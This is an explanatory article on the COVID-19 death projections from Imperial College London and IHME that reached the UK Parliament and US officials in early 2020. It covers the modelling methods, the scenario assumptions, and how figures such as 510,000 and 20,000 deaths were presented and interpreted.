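# Epidemic model projections presented to legislators in early 2020

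## How an epidemic projection works and what it claims

In March and April 2020, politicians in Britain and the United States had projections of COVID-19 deaths before them when they decided how far to restrict daily life. The best-known projections came from the COVID-19 Response Team at Imperial College London and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a health statistics centre at the University of Washington in Seattle. Their figures reached the UK Parliament, the White House and the US Congress, and people have argued ever since about whether the figures were too high, too low or misread.

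Imperial's projections of COVID-19 deaths depended on the control measures and behaviour they assumed. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually known as Report 9, was published on 16 March. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if there were no control measures and nobody changed their behaviour of their own accord. Nine days later its lead author, Neil Ferguson, told MPs that deaths would probably be unlikely to exceed about 20,000 under what he called "effectively a lockdown" (transcript of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks*, 2020). He cited the same report for the lower figure and had not changed his mind in between.

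### From one case to a death toll

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each case infects. Its value at the start of an epidemic, before immunity or control measures, is R0. Imperial used an R0 of 2.4, estimated from the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. At 2.4, ten cases lead to 24, then to about 58, then to about 138. Imperial assumed an average of 6.5 days between one round of infections and the next, so those three rounds take less than three weeks.

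The infection fatality ratio (IFR) is the share of all infected people who die. The denominator includes people with no symptoms, whom testing mostly missed in early 2020, so the IFR is lower than the ratio of deaths to confirmed cases. Imperial's average for Great Britain was 0.9%, with estimates ranging from 0.002% for children under ten to 9.3% for people over 80.

To get from these two numbers to a death toll, a modeller also needs the share of the population that catches the virus before the epidemic burns out. Epidemiologists call this the final size, and there is a short equation for it. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* contains a plain derivation. Let z be the share of people who catch the virus over the whole epidemic. Each of them passes it on R0 times on average, counting attempts on people who have already had it.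 Spread over the whole population, that makes R0 × z attempts per person. If the attempts fall at random, the chance that a given person receives none at all is exp(−R0 × z). But the people who receive none are exactly the people who escape, and their share is 1 − z. Hence:

z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z)

The unknown, z, appears on both sides of the equation, so we solve it by repeated substitution. With R0 = 2.4, substituting z = 1 into the right-hand side gives 0.909. Substituting that result gives 0.887, and the next step gives 0.881. The sequence settles just below 0.88, which means about 88% of the population catches the virus. The result is the same whether everyone infects two or three others or a few people infect dozens, because the equation uses only the average.

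Imperial's simulation produced 81%. The equation assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, but people mix mostly with their own household, workmates and age group, and the virus can run out of people to infect in some groups when it has barely begun to spread in others. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Indication of demographic and epidemiological data on early-stage risks*, measured the effect with contact surveys from three Chinese cities. At an R0 of 2.5, uniform mixing gave 89.3% infected, and models with realistic age groups gave between 82.8% and 84.1%. Part of that drop comes from their assumption that children catch the virus less easily than adults. *Quantifying age-specific household contacts in Aotearoa New Zealand for infectious disease modelling* also found a noticeably smaller epidemic when it simulated individual households than in models without them,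 because the virus soon runs out of people to infect within each home. The two kinds of model used the same transmission rates but not the same R0, so the comparison shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

Multiplication then gives the death toll. If 81% of 66 million people, roughly the population of the UK, catch the virus, about 53.5 million are infected. If 0.9% of those infected die, there are about 480,000 deaths.

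The published total was 510,000 deaths. Rounding explains most of the gap between this and the hand calculation, since an average IFR just under 0.95% rounds to 0.9% but gives 508,000 deaths. The simulation also applied a separate IFR to each age group, so its total depends on the ages of those infected. An infection in someone over 80 was about 60 times as likely to be fatal as one in someone in their forties. The hand calculation is also slightly too high in one respect, because it includes Northern Ireland and Imperial modelled only Great Britain. Neither figure includes the extra deaths expected once hospitals are full.

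A gap of 30,000 is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. Imperial's 95% credible interval for the IFR, which should contain the true value with 95% probability, was 0.4% to 1.4%. The same multiplication with those two values gives roughly 210,000 and 750,000 deaths. R0 has less effect on the unmitigated total. By 25 March, Ferguson had told MPs that his team was revising its estimate of R0 up to 3 or slightly more, which raises the infected share in the simple equation only from 88% to 94%.

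### Mitigation and suppression

Control measures reduce R. If they prevent a third of transmission, R falls from 2.4 to 1.6 and the epidemic grows more slowly. If they also stay in place throughout, the equation gives a final size of 64%. This is mitigation, which slows the epidemic and flattens its peak but lets it continue until enough people are immune. If the measures prevent three fifths of transmission, R falls to 0.96, each case causes fewer than one new case on average, and case numbers decline. Measures strong enough to do this and to keep numbers low afterwards are called suppression. The dividing line is R = 1. Reaching it requires cutting transmission by about 58% if R0 is 2.4 and by two thirds if R0 is 3, which is why Ferguson told the committee that the upward revision strengthened the case for stricter distancing.

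Suppression lowers deaths by lowering the number of infections. At an IFR of 0.9%, 20,000 deaths correspond to some 2.2 million infections, or about 3% of the population. This is consistent with another of Ferguson's answers, that the virus would affect up to 5% of Londoners, or 10% at most, over the next six months, with little increase after that if suppression worked.

The low figure of 20,000 also depends on the restrictions, or something equally effective, continuing for the whole period it covers. Holmdahl and Buckee (2020), in *Wrong but Useful*, point out that an epidemic in a transmission model can die away either because the virus runs out of people to infect or because something cuts the contacts between them. After successful suppression nearly everyone is still susceptible, so if the measures are lifted with nothing in their place, R goes back almost to where it began.

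### Simulating transmission and fitting curves

Imperial and IHME built their figures in quite different ways, and the difference decided which questions each group could answer.

Imperial's model was mechanistic, meaning that it represented how the virus spreads. The team adapted a simulation from earlier work on pandemic influenza. It placed simulated people in households, schools and workplaces to match census data, and let them infect one another there and in the wider community. About a third of transmission took place at home, a third at school or work and a third elsewhere. Such a model represents a policy as a change in contacts. For home isolation, the team assumed that 70% of households would comply and that people with symptoms would cut their contacts outside the home by 75% for seven days. The modeller can change those settings and run the program again to get a new death toll,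 so one model can cover dozens of policies.

The drawback is that the model needs many inputs that nobody knew well in March 2020. Holmdahl and Buckee single out three: how well infection protects against reinfection, how much people without symptoms spread the virus, and how often people meet, with or without restrictions.

IHME at first fitted a curve. Findl and Suárez (2021), in *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, describe the method in detail. The team assumed that total deaths in each place would follow an S-shaped curve:

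D(t) = (p / 2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here D(t) is the death rate accumulated by day t, and erf is the error function, a standard S-shaped curve. p is the final level of D(t), β is the day on which deaths peak, and α sets how steeply they rise. The team estimated these three numbers from deaths so far, and relied on Wuhan, the only place with a complete first wave, to estimate the effect of distancing measures. The formula has no terms for infection, immunity or contacts. It also makes daily deaths fall exactly as fast as they rose, which did not happen in Spain and other places where deaths had peaked.

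IHME's director, Christopher Murray, gave reasons for this choice in remarks quoted by Findl and Suárez. He objected that mechanistic models showed growth until everybody was infected, whereas distancing in Wuhan had brought an early peak, and that Imperial was in effect assuming that people would carry on as normal. His objection holds for the projection of 510,000 deaths, which assumed no measures and no spontaneous change in behaviour, a scenario that Ferguson and colleagues themselves called unlikely. It does not hold for their other runs, which reduced contacts through many combinations of measures, although the simulated people still became more cautious only if the modellers specified it.

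For legislators, a more important limit of curve fitting is that the curve includes the effects of whatever was done to control the outbreaks it is based on. *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (Schroeder, 2021) notes that the early outbreaks used to fit IHME's curve had all met with strict distancing. IHME therefore could not use the curve to project what would happen without it. Holmdahl and Buckee consider purely statistical models useful for allocating resources over the next few weeks, but generally unsuited to judging what a policy achieves.

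Curve fitters and mechanistic modellers also report uncertainty differently. A curve fitter usually gives a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the later observed value with a stated probability such as 95%. A mechanistic modeller more often reruns the simulation with different inputs and reports the results side by side. Holmdahl and Buckee warn that published ranges usually reflect only one kind of uncertainty and can make the results look more certain than they are.

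### Forecasts and conditional projections

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, taking everything into account, including what governments and people are expected to do. A conditional projection is a statement of what would happen under a given set of conditions, called a scenario, and does not imply that those conditions will hold. British officials often used a scenario called the reasonable worst case, which is a planning assumption about a severe but plausible outcome, not a forecast.

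Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, explain how the two are related. Both rest on assumptions. A forecaster folds the uncertainty about those assumptions into the answer, while someone making projections pulls a few of them out and varies them openly. If the scenarios between them cover everything that might happen, without overlapping, and each has a probability, then a weighted sum of projections is a forecast:

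P(outcome) = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(outcome given scenario)

A conditional projection estimates the chance of an outcome under a given policy, but a forecast also requires the chance that the government will adopt that policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government will either lock down or take no measures, and that the chance of more than 100,000 deaths is 5% under a lockdown and 99% without measures. If the government is 90% likely to lock down, the forecast chance of more than 100,000 deaths is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 14%. If it is 50% likely to lock down, the forecast chance is 52%, even though the epidemiology is the same.

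Forecasts and projections therefore suit different users. Schroeder gives the example of a hospital administrator buying ventilators, who has no say over national policy and needs a forecast of how many patients will arrive. A governor deciding whether to close businesses needs at least two projections, one with the closures and one without, because any forecast of deaths already includes a guess about what the governor will do. The difference between the two projections is an estimate of what the closures would achieve.

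IHME's COVID-19 health service utilization forecasting team (2020) stated in *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* that hospital planners need forecasts of the most likely trajectory. Yet when IHME announced its first results, it offered them to local, state and federal health policymakers as well as hospital administrators. Whether those results were forecasts is disputed, and Schroeder argues that they were conditional projections.

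Researchers can check a forecast by comparing it with what happened. A projection is harder to check because it assumes a scenario, and the world seldom follows any scenario exactly. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, split the gap between projection and observation into the model's error and the effect of departing from the scenario. Suppose that a team projects 50,000 deaths under strict distancing, the country distances only loosely, and 90,000 people die. Suppose also that strict distancing would have led to 70,000 deaths. Then 20,000 of the 40,000 difference is the model's error, and the other 20,000 arose because the country departed from the scenario. In practice, researchers can only estimate the 70,000 figure, because strict distancing did not occur. The two parts can also cancel out, so a projection that matches the eventual death toll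 may still come from a bad model.

### The institutions and the dates

In Britain, scientific advice went through SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which assessed evidence for ministers and, as Ferguson told MPs, did not recommend policy. House of Commons select committees are cross-party groups of MPs who question ministers, officials and outside experts in public but do not make government policy. In Washington, the White House Coronavirus Task Force, with Deborah Birx as its response coordinator, led the federal effort and briefed the press. IHME was outside government and published its figures on a public website, which it kept updating.

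The main events, all in 2020, ran as follows.

- 11 March: The World Health Organization declared a pandemic.
- 16 March: Imperial published Report 9.
- 17 March: Sir Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, gave evidence to MPs, on record in the House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee's *Coronavirus* (2020). Medical Xpress (2020) reported Vallance's remark that 20,000 deaths or fewer would be "a good outcome".
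- 23 March: The UK went into lockdown, as The London Economic records.
- 25 March: Ferguson gave the Science and Technology Committee the figure of 20,000.
- 26 March: IHME released its first model, according to Findl and Suárez.
- 29 March: Birx cited the IHME model at a White House briefing.
- 5 April: Ferguson told the BBC that UK deaths could reach between about 7,000 and 20,000 under the measures in force, in remarks that appear in Dawn's *UK coronavirus deaths could reach 7,000 to 20,000* (2020).
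- 8 April: IHME's website showed about 60,000 US deaths, under a heading that, as Schroeder notes, stated the assumption of full social distancing through May.
- 17 April: IHME changed its method so that deaths could fall more slowly than they had risen.
- 5 May: Vallance returned to the Health and Social Care Committee with Jenny Harries, the deputy chief medical officer, for the session published in the House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee's *Management of the Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020).
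- 15 May: The *New England Journal of Medicine* published Holmdahl and Buckee's guide to what such models can and cannot show.

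## What the Imperial team told the UK Parliament

MPs questioned Vallance about the Imperial projections on 17 March and Ferguson on 25 March. Both men's answers depended on the scenarios in Report 9, which Ferguson and colleagues had published on 16 March. The scenarios projected deaths and demand for hospital beds in Great Britain and the United States.

### The assumptions

The team used average class sizes and commuting distances to lay out the schools and workplaces in its simulation. It set contacts per person in schools at double those elsewhere, because that ratio had reproduced the infection rates among children in past influenza pandemics. In the simulation, infected people developed symptoms after 5.1 days and became infectious 12 hours before symptoms began. Those with symptoms were 50% more infectious than those without, and people who recovered were immune in the short term.

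In the model, 4.4% of infected people went to hospital. Of those patients, 30% needed critical care for ten days each, and half of those in critical care died. About 1.3% of all infections therefore led to critical care, or roughly 700,000 patients in Great Britain in an unmitigated epidemic. The team put the country's maximum capacity at about 5,000 critical care beds. The 30% figure came from early reports that a hospital specialist shared privately, and the death rate in critical care was based on clinicians' opinion.

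The team had no data on how readily children caught the virus, so it assumed they caught it as easily as adults. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, requested by the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, Ferguson (2023) accepted that this assumption was wrong for children under 14 in the first wave. The model therefore probably overstated the effect of closing schools, especially primary schools.

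The team modelled five measures in detail:

| Measure | Assumed effect on contacts | Assumed compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Case isolation | People with symptoms stay at home for 7 days and cut contacts outside the household by 75% | 70% of households |
| Household quarantine | The whole household stays at home for 14 days after a case; contacts in the community fall by 75% and contacts at home double | 50% of households |
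| Distancing of over-70s | Workplace contacts fall by 50% and other outside contacts by 75%; contacts at home rise by 25% | 75% |
| Distancing of the whole population | Contacts outside home, school and work fall by 75% and workplace contacts by 25%; contacts at home rise by 25% | All households |
| School and university closure | All schools and three quarters of universities close; students' families have 50% more contacts at home and 25% more in the community | Set by government |

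Nobody had measured most of these effects for COVID-19. When the team first modelled similar measures for SAGE in February, it warned that even for influenza it had reliable estimates only for school closure, and that it had chosen plausible values for the rest. It also looked at a ban on mass gatherings, but expected this to have little effect because people spend few hours at such events.

### Deaths under each policy

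The table below gives the projected deaths. The first two rows use an R0 of 2.4. The suppression rows cover two years, and their ranges reflect R0 values from 2.0 to 2.6 and several rules for when restrictions begin.

| Scenario | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated epidemic | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| Best mitigation: case isolation, household quarantine and distancing of over-70s | about 250,000 | 1.1 to 1.2 million |
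| Suppression with schools open: case isolation, household quarantine and general distancing | 44,000 to 120,000 | not given |
| Suppression without household quarantine: case isolation, general distancing and closures | 6,400 to 71,000 | not given |
| Suppression with all four measures | 5,600 to 48,000 | not given |

Ferguson and colleagues introduced the unmitigated case with the words "In the (unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". They had already said in the introduction that people were highly likely to change their behaviour without being told to. The report's summary does not include the estimate of 510,000 deaths in the unmitigated case. Its only statement about the number of deaths is that a mitigated epidemic would probably cause hundreds of thousands. Ferguson later defended including the unmitigated case, saying that modellers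 need a baseline without intervention to measure an intervention's effect. He also thought the figure of 510,000 was optimistic, since more people would die once hospitals could not treat them.

Mitigation measures lasted three months in the simulation, or four for the over-70s. With case isolation and household quarantine, the simulation projected 349,000 deaths in Great Britain. When the team added general distancing for the same three months, the total rose to between 415,000 and 443,000, because general distancing held infections down so well that few people were immune when it ended, and a second wave followed. In the suppression scenarios, where the same three measures could continue for two years, deaths at the same R0 were between 85,000 and 98,000. The number of lives general distancing would save therefore depended on how long it lasted.

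In the suppression scenarios, general distancing and closures began when the number of new COVID-19 patients in intensive care passed a threshold, set between 60 and 400 a week, and stopped when it fell to a quarter of that level. Case isolation and household quarantine, where used, stayed in place throughout. With all four measures and an R0 of 2.4, distancing was in force for 71% to 78% of the two years. The team expected restrictions to continue until a vaccine was available, potentially for 18 months or more, and wrote that it was not at all certain suppression would succeed in the long term.

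The published report gave two different minimum sets of measures for suppression. The summary listed general distancing, case isolation and household quarantine, with closures as a possible addition. The discussion at the end included closures but left out household quarantine. The difference mattered because, at an R0 of 2.4, the package in the summary led to a projected peak of around 10,000 patients in intensive care, twice the available beds. Ferguson and colleagues supplied SAGE with another version on the same day. It had the same death tables, but its summary called for all four measures, at least initially.

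### What SAGE and ministers had seen before publication

The government's advisers already knew much of this by 16 March, and Ferguson gives a detailed account of what they saw and when. He had no meetings or discussions with ministers during the pandemic, so Imperial's results reached ministers through officials, chiefly Vallance and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England.

SAGE first saw a range of distancing scenarios from Imperial on 25 February. Imperial's paper gave case numbers but no deaths, although Ferguson believes that those present understood the likely scale. Some of the packages were strong enough to push R below 1. Whitty's immediate reaction was that they might move the epidemic into the autumn or winter, when hospitals are busiest. For the next two weeks, SAGE therefore asked mainly for modelling of policies that would flatten the first peak without causing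 a second.

The modelling first included deaths and hospital demand on 3 March. Imperial and a team at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had worked separately and reached similar results. A summary for the meeting warned that, in the reasonable worst case, demand for beds would greatly exceed supply under any of the mitigation measures. But SAGE's minutes recorded that the infection fatality ratio was likely to be lower than the 1% assumed in that scenario. Ferguson disagreed, and said at several meetings that 1% was a likely value. Modellers could therefore see a projection as a central estimate while officials saw the same one as an extreme case for planning.

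Later modelling examined when to start and stop restrictions, including some that would suppress the first wave. One paper from this work, dated 6 March, is now public as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Timing and triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions to reduce Covid-19 mortality* (2025). Its title differs from Report 9's by only a few words.

By 10 March, Ferguson thought officials were treating the projections as unlikely to happen. At SAGE that day, he asked the people from the prime minister's office whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. He then emailed Ben Warner, a Number 10 official, that the science would support the current plan if the prime minister and the cabinet understood and accepted the likely death toll. He thought the worst outcome would be to choose mitigation and then abandon it mid-crisis because the death toll had turned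 out to be unacceptable.

Ferguson did not strongly urge suppression before 13 March. He did not think advisers should choose the policy, and he doubted that a country could keep such restrictions going until a vaccine arrived. His Imperial colleague Steven Riley saw an adviser's role differently and argued for suppression in a paper that government modellers discussed on 11 March.

### How far the report changed policy

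At a tense SAGE meeting on 13 March, Ferguson asked NHS England's representatives whether hospitals could cope with any of the mitigation scenarios, even with every extra bed they could find. They said no, which he had not heard them say formally before. The next day officials asked Imperial for slides comparing mitigation with suppression, and Ferguson believes that senior ministers saw them on the morning of 15 March. Imperial gave the finished report to the government on 16 March and published it at 5pm. An hour later the health secretary, Matt Hancock, told the Commons that the disease was accelerating and that 53 people had died, according to Hansard's *Monday 16th March 2020* (2020).

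The report probably had a large effect. In it, Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time", and wrote that their results had informed British policy in the preceding weeks. SAGE received the report at its meeting on 16 March, where it moved sharply towards advising stricter measures. The government announced general social distancing the same day.

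Ferguson gives the published report less credit. He says the government had essentially taken the decision on 15 March, and many European countries had taken it earlier. According to him, SAGE changed its advice because the government now regarded overwhelmed hospitals as unacceptable and because early intensive care figures suggested that the epidemic was further advanced than anyone had thought. He adds that the team could have made the same case with a much simpler model, and that the London School's results were very similar.

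Ferguson was describing his own influence three years later, when the lockdown was controversial, so his account should be treated with some caution. But the order of events supports it. The report was published after ministers met on 15 March, so its publication could not have caused their decision. They probably saw slides from the same team, though, and Ferguson had sent Vallance and Whitty some of the report's results that day. Imperial's modelling therefore contributed to the decision, alongside the hospital figures and the answer from NHS England. Publication mattered more to MPs, because it gave them the detailed death projections that advisers had been discussing in private for almost two weeks.

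Report 9 is less closely linked to the lockdown of 23 March. Its strongest package of measures resembled what the government announced between 16 and 20 March, including school closures, and the word "lockdown" appears only once in the report. Imperial presented no new work at SAGE's meeting on 23 March, where members concluded that the epidemic was growing faster than they had expected and that London in particular needed further measures. According to *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that all four UK governments received "clear and compelling advice" to lock down. Report 9 can have supplied only part of that advice.

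### Vallance's evidence on 17 March

The day after publication, Vallance appeared before the House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee. Its chair, Jeremy Hunt, asked whether the strategy had changed from mitigation to suppression over the weekend. Vallance replied that the aim had always been to save lives and protect the vulnerable, and that the choice between the words suppression, delay and mitigation was semantic. Report 9, however, treated mitigation and suppression as different strategies. A few answers later, Vallance said the aim was to get R below 1, which is suppression by Imperial's definition.

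Hunt, an MP, raised the figure of 20,000 without giving a source. He suggested that if the new measures worked as hoped, total deaths could fall below that number instead of reaching the hundreds of thousands, and he acknowledged that this was the optimistic case. Vallance agreed that this was the hope. He said 20,000 deaths or fewer would be a good outcome, though still horrible, and compared the figure with the roughly 8,000 excess deaths that seasonal influenza is thought to cause each year. He did not say how likely that outcome was.

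The figure was also very optimistic for the measures in force that day. People with symptoms were isolating, their households were in quarantine, and the government had asked everyone to keep their distance, with stricter advice for the over-70s, but schools were still open. Report 9 projected at least 44,000 deaths under the closest suppression package, and 85,000 or more at an R0 of 2.4. That package did not include special protection for older people, which Vallance told the committee might reduce deaths by 20% to 30%, but even a 30% reduction in the lowest figure leaves about 31,000. Every total below 20,000 in the team's tables required school closures, which the government announced the next day. Vallance said that further measures were under consideration, so his hope may have included them.

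Nobody asked for a confidence interval on the 20,000 figure, but Luke Evans, another member of the committee, asked for one on Vallance's estimates of how much each measure might lower the peak of the epidemic. Vallance had said that case isolation might lower it by about 20%, household quarantine by 25% and general distancing by 50%. He told Evans that the interval was very wide. For case isolation he gave a range of 15% to 25%, and warned that even this came from a model and was not a precise estimate.

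Hunt also mentioned a working assumption that cases had been doubling every five to six days, and Vallance did not correct it. In a further statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson put the doubling time in mid-March at between 3.7 and 4.2 days. Over two weeks, an epidemic that doubles every five and a half days grows about sixfold, while one that doubles every four days grows about elevenfold, so the same delay in imposing restrictions allows far more infections.

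### Ferguson's evidence on 25 March

Ferguson spoke to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee by video two days into the national lockdown, while recovering from COVID-19. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, first asked about SAGE's membership and advice, and then why estimates of the demand for intensive care had arrived so late. Ferguson explained that on 1 March the modellers had assumed that about half of the patients with severe disease could manage without invasive ventilation. Experience in Italy and the UK showed that this was too optimistic, and the estimated need for ventilators roughly doubled. Over the same period, NHS England was working out how many beds it could add.

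The next exchange shows how easily a figure could be applied to the wrong scenario. Clark said the paper projected that peak demand for intensive care would be 30 times capacity. Ferguson told him that this was the unmitigated case, and that the best mitigation would reduce it to about eight times. He added that the NHS had since found more beds, which reduced the gap to about threefold. Clark asked whether that was the gap under the measures the prime minister had announced that week. Ferguson said it was not, because the threefold gap applied to the mitigation strategy, which the government had not followed. Under the current strategy, he expected some areas to come very close to capacity, but was "reasonably confident" that the country as a whole would stay within it.

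Clark called this tremendously reassuring, but acknowledged that Ferguson was predicting something that had not happened yet. He then asked when the epidemic would peak, how many people it would affect in the next six months, and how many would die. Ferguson attached a condition to each answer. He said demand for intensive care would peak in two and a half to three weeks if the measures worked, and stressed the "if". He said the number of infections was very difficult to assess, would vary from place to place, and depended on suppression.

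Ferguson gave a figure of about 20,000 deaths under "effectively a lockdown", which he attributed to Report 9. He said that he did not have a detailed projection based on the latest data, that deaths could be substantially lower, and that the team would need to refine the estimate with its current modelling. Clark did not ask what the figure assumed, what period it covered or how confident Ferguson was in it, and handed over to Aaron Bell, who had questions about other recent studies.

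Ferguson gave the figure for mitigation only because Bell asked about economic damage. Bell cited an argument that a large enough fall in national income would cause more deaths than it prevented. Ferguson called this a valid consideration, and spoke of weighing a mitigation scenario with over 200,000 deaths against the economic cost. He added that perhaps half to two thirds of those dying from COVID-19 might have died by the end of the year anyway. He said the policy had been decided on the evidence that the NHS could not cope.

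The two conditional figures came four questions apart, in answers to different people. No one mentioned the projected total of 510,000 deaths in an unmitigated epidemic while Ferguson was giving evidence, but some of the press soon contrasted it with the figure of 20,000 and reported a U-turn.

Clark read out a question from an absent colleague, Graham Stringer, about how far the model's results depended on R0 and other inputs. Ferguson replied that the epidemic in Europe was growing faster than early Chinese data had suggested, so his team was raising its estimate of R0 to about 3. Clark's final question was a better test of the projections. He asked whether the inputs were now stable, and whether the reassurance about hospitals depended on their not changing. Ferguson expected further changes, but not large enough to undermine his conclusions, and neither man returned to the 20,000 figure.

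Imperial's news story about the session, Johns's *J-IDEA’s Neil Ferguson tells MPs lockdown can help NHS manage coronavirus*, opened with intensive care and did not include the figure.

### Where the 20,000 came from

No sentence in Report 9 gives 20,000 as a limit. The nearest basis for it is the table of suppression scenarios, where the column for all four measures contains these totals for Great Britain over two years:

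| New intensive care cases per week that trigger restrictions | R0 = 2.0 | R0 = 2.2 | R0 = 2.4 | R0 = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5,600 | 6,900 | 8,700 | 12,000 |
| 100 | 8,300 | 10,000 | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| 200 | 14,000 | 17,000 | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| 300 | 21,000 | 26,000 | 34,000 | 40,000 |
| 400 | 26,000 | 31,000 | 39,000 | 48,000 |

At the team's central R0 of 2.4, the totals run from 8,700 to 39,000, and 20,000 falls between the second and third rows. Ten of the table's twenty totals are above 20,000, but they are not equally likely, so the chance of exceeding 20,000 is not necessarily one half. The table supports "unlikely to exceed" only if the government acted before weekly admissions to intensive care reached about 200. Ferguson did not mention that condition, the two-year period or the range of R0 values to the committee.

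By 25 March the estimate of R0 had risen to about 3, above the highest value in the table. According to Ferguson, the UK had also passed the highest trigger, 400 cases in a week, by 22 March, the day before the lockdown began. The UK's scenario was therefore beyond the bottom right-hand corner of the table, where the total is 48,000 deaths. Along the bottom row, deaths rise by roughly a fifth to a quarter with each 0.2 increase in R0. Two more increases at that rate would bring the total to about 70,000 at an R0 of 3. This is a rough extrapolation, not a model result, but it suggests how far the published scenarios already were from 20,000 when Ferguson gave that figure.

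The lockdown, however, was stricter than anything in the table, because the modelled package left three quarters of workplace contacts in place. Ferguson and colleagues had described all four measures together as "short of a complete lockdown", which would also stop people going to work. Ferguson could reasonably expect the real restrictions to work better than the modelled ones, but the team had not simulated a lockdown, so the report contained no estimate of how much better. He told MPs that he was reporting an assessment from 16 March, but that assessment did not cover the condition he attached to it, "effectively a lockdown".

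Ferguson wrote in 2023 that the suppression scenarios had underestimated deaths in the first wave, because the UK began suppression later than in any of them.

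## What US officials and Congress were told

Members of Congress learned of the projections mostly second hand, through staff meetings, the press and televised White House briefings, whereas MPs in London could question Ferguson directly. When a House committee asked about one of the projections on 12 March, all five witnesses were government officials and none was a modeller.

### The estimate of 70 to 150 million infections

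On 10 March 2020, Brian Monahan, the attending physician of Congress, told a closed meeting of senior Senate staff from both parties that he expected 70 to 150 million people in the country to catch the virus. The estimate became public through Axios' *Congressional doctor predicts 70 million-150 million U.S. coronavirus cases*, which cited two sources briefed on the meeting. One of them said Monahan added that about 80% of those who caught the virus would ultimately be fine. The article did not include a projected number of deaths, a time period or any assumptions about control measures.

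Monahan's range, between 21% and 45% of the US population, is hard to interpret without the missing conditions. Under the simple final-size equation, an epidemic that ends after infecting that share has a reproduction number of only about 1.1 to 1.3, roughly half of Imperial's R0. His estimate makes sense if he assumed substantial distancing or counted only part of the epidemic. It was probably much too low as an estimate of what would happen if nobody did anything. Even so, at Imperial's average infection fatality ratio of 0.9%, it implies between 630,000 and 1.35 million deaths.

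Two days later, Rashida Tlaib, a Democrat from Michigan, raised the estimate with Anthony Fauci at a hearing of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform. Fauci was director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and a member of the White House task force. The hearing began on 11 March but stopped when President Trump and Vice President Pence called the witnesses away to an urgent meeting, so Tlaib's turn came late on the second day. The committee's official transcript is *Coronavirus Preparedness and Response* (2020).

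Tlaib told Fauci what Monahan had said and asked, "is he wrong?" Fauci asked whose estimate it was, then advised care with such predictions because they came from a model and "all models are as good as the assumptions that you put into the model". Tlaib asked whether testing would help pin the number down. Fauci said it would not, because the number of cases would depend on how the country responded with containment and mitigation. He also complained that when modellers give a lower and a higher figure, the press picks the higher one. He said a model of the Ebola outbreak had allowed for as many as a million cases, and "We didn't have a million." Tlaib replied, "Oh, that is great," and moved on to hospital staffing in her district.

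Fauci's point that the number of infections would depend partly on policy was true and useful, but he neither accepted nor rejected Monahan's range. Legislators did not learn what response the range assumed, how far a stronger response might reduce it, or how many people might die. Fauci's Ebola example also encouraged them to discount high figures in general. He did not mention the conditions attached to the Ebola projection, and without them a listener could only take it for a failed prediction.

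After hearing the answer, Tlaib entered the Axios article in the hearing record and said that Congress needed to keep its sense of urgency and pass further aid. The day before, Fauci had told the committee's chair, Carolyn Maloney, that the worst was yet to come and that how much worse it got would depend on containment and mitigation. Members who attended both days would have known that the epidemic was going to get worse, but they lacked figures comparing the outcome under weak measures with the outcome under strong ones.

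Members of Congress also received information outside the hearing. Stacey Plaskett, the delegate for the Virgin Islands, said the witnesses had briefed House members that morning and had also gone to the Senate. Fred Keller of Pennsylvania described a bipartisan briefing at the Capitol and a call with the White House. Officials may have discussed projections in these briefings or on the call, but the hearing transcript does not record what they said.

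### IHME's first total

IHME began its modelling to help hospitals around Seattle plan for a surge of patients. In its first paper, in late March, the team estimated that COVID-19 would kill 81,114 people in the United States over the next four months, with a 95% interval of 38,242 to 162,106.

The team fitted its curve to deaths in each state and added up the results. It also included a variable for the timing of distancing measures. Schroeder quotes the paper's explanation that Wuhan had brought in all four such measures within six days of reaching 0.31 deaths per million people. In a state of ten million, that rate equals about three deaths.

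IHME assumed that the whole country would follow Wuhan's example and adopt what its website called "full social distancing", which meant strict stay-at-home orders, closed schools, closed non-essential businesses and severe limits on travel. It assumed that any state that had not yet taken these steps would do so within seven days and, by the early April version, that every state would keep them in place until 30 May. The paper warned that its results would be valid only if all states implemented and enforced distancing vigorously, but it did not argue that they would.

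The interval around the first total is easy to misread because it reflected only the team's uncertainty about deaths under full distancing, not the possibility that some states would refuse to distance. Schroeder points out that this hardly mattered around Seattle, where strict distancing began early. The omission mattered a great deal in Washington, D.C., because officials there were about to apply the same model to fifty states with very different policies.

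### The White House range

Trump had issued national guidelines, "15 Days to Slow the Spread", on 16 March and had spoken of reopening the country by Easter, 12 April. On 29 March, in the Rose Garden, he extended the guidelines to 30 April. He and his advisers gave the main figures that evening and promised the supporting data for Tuesday 31 March (White House, 2020).

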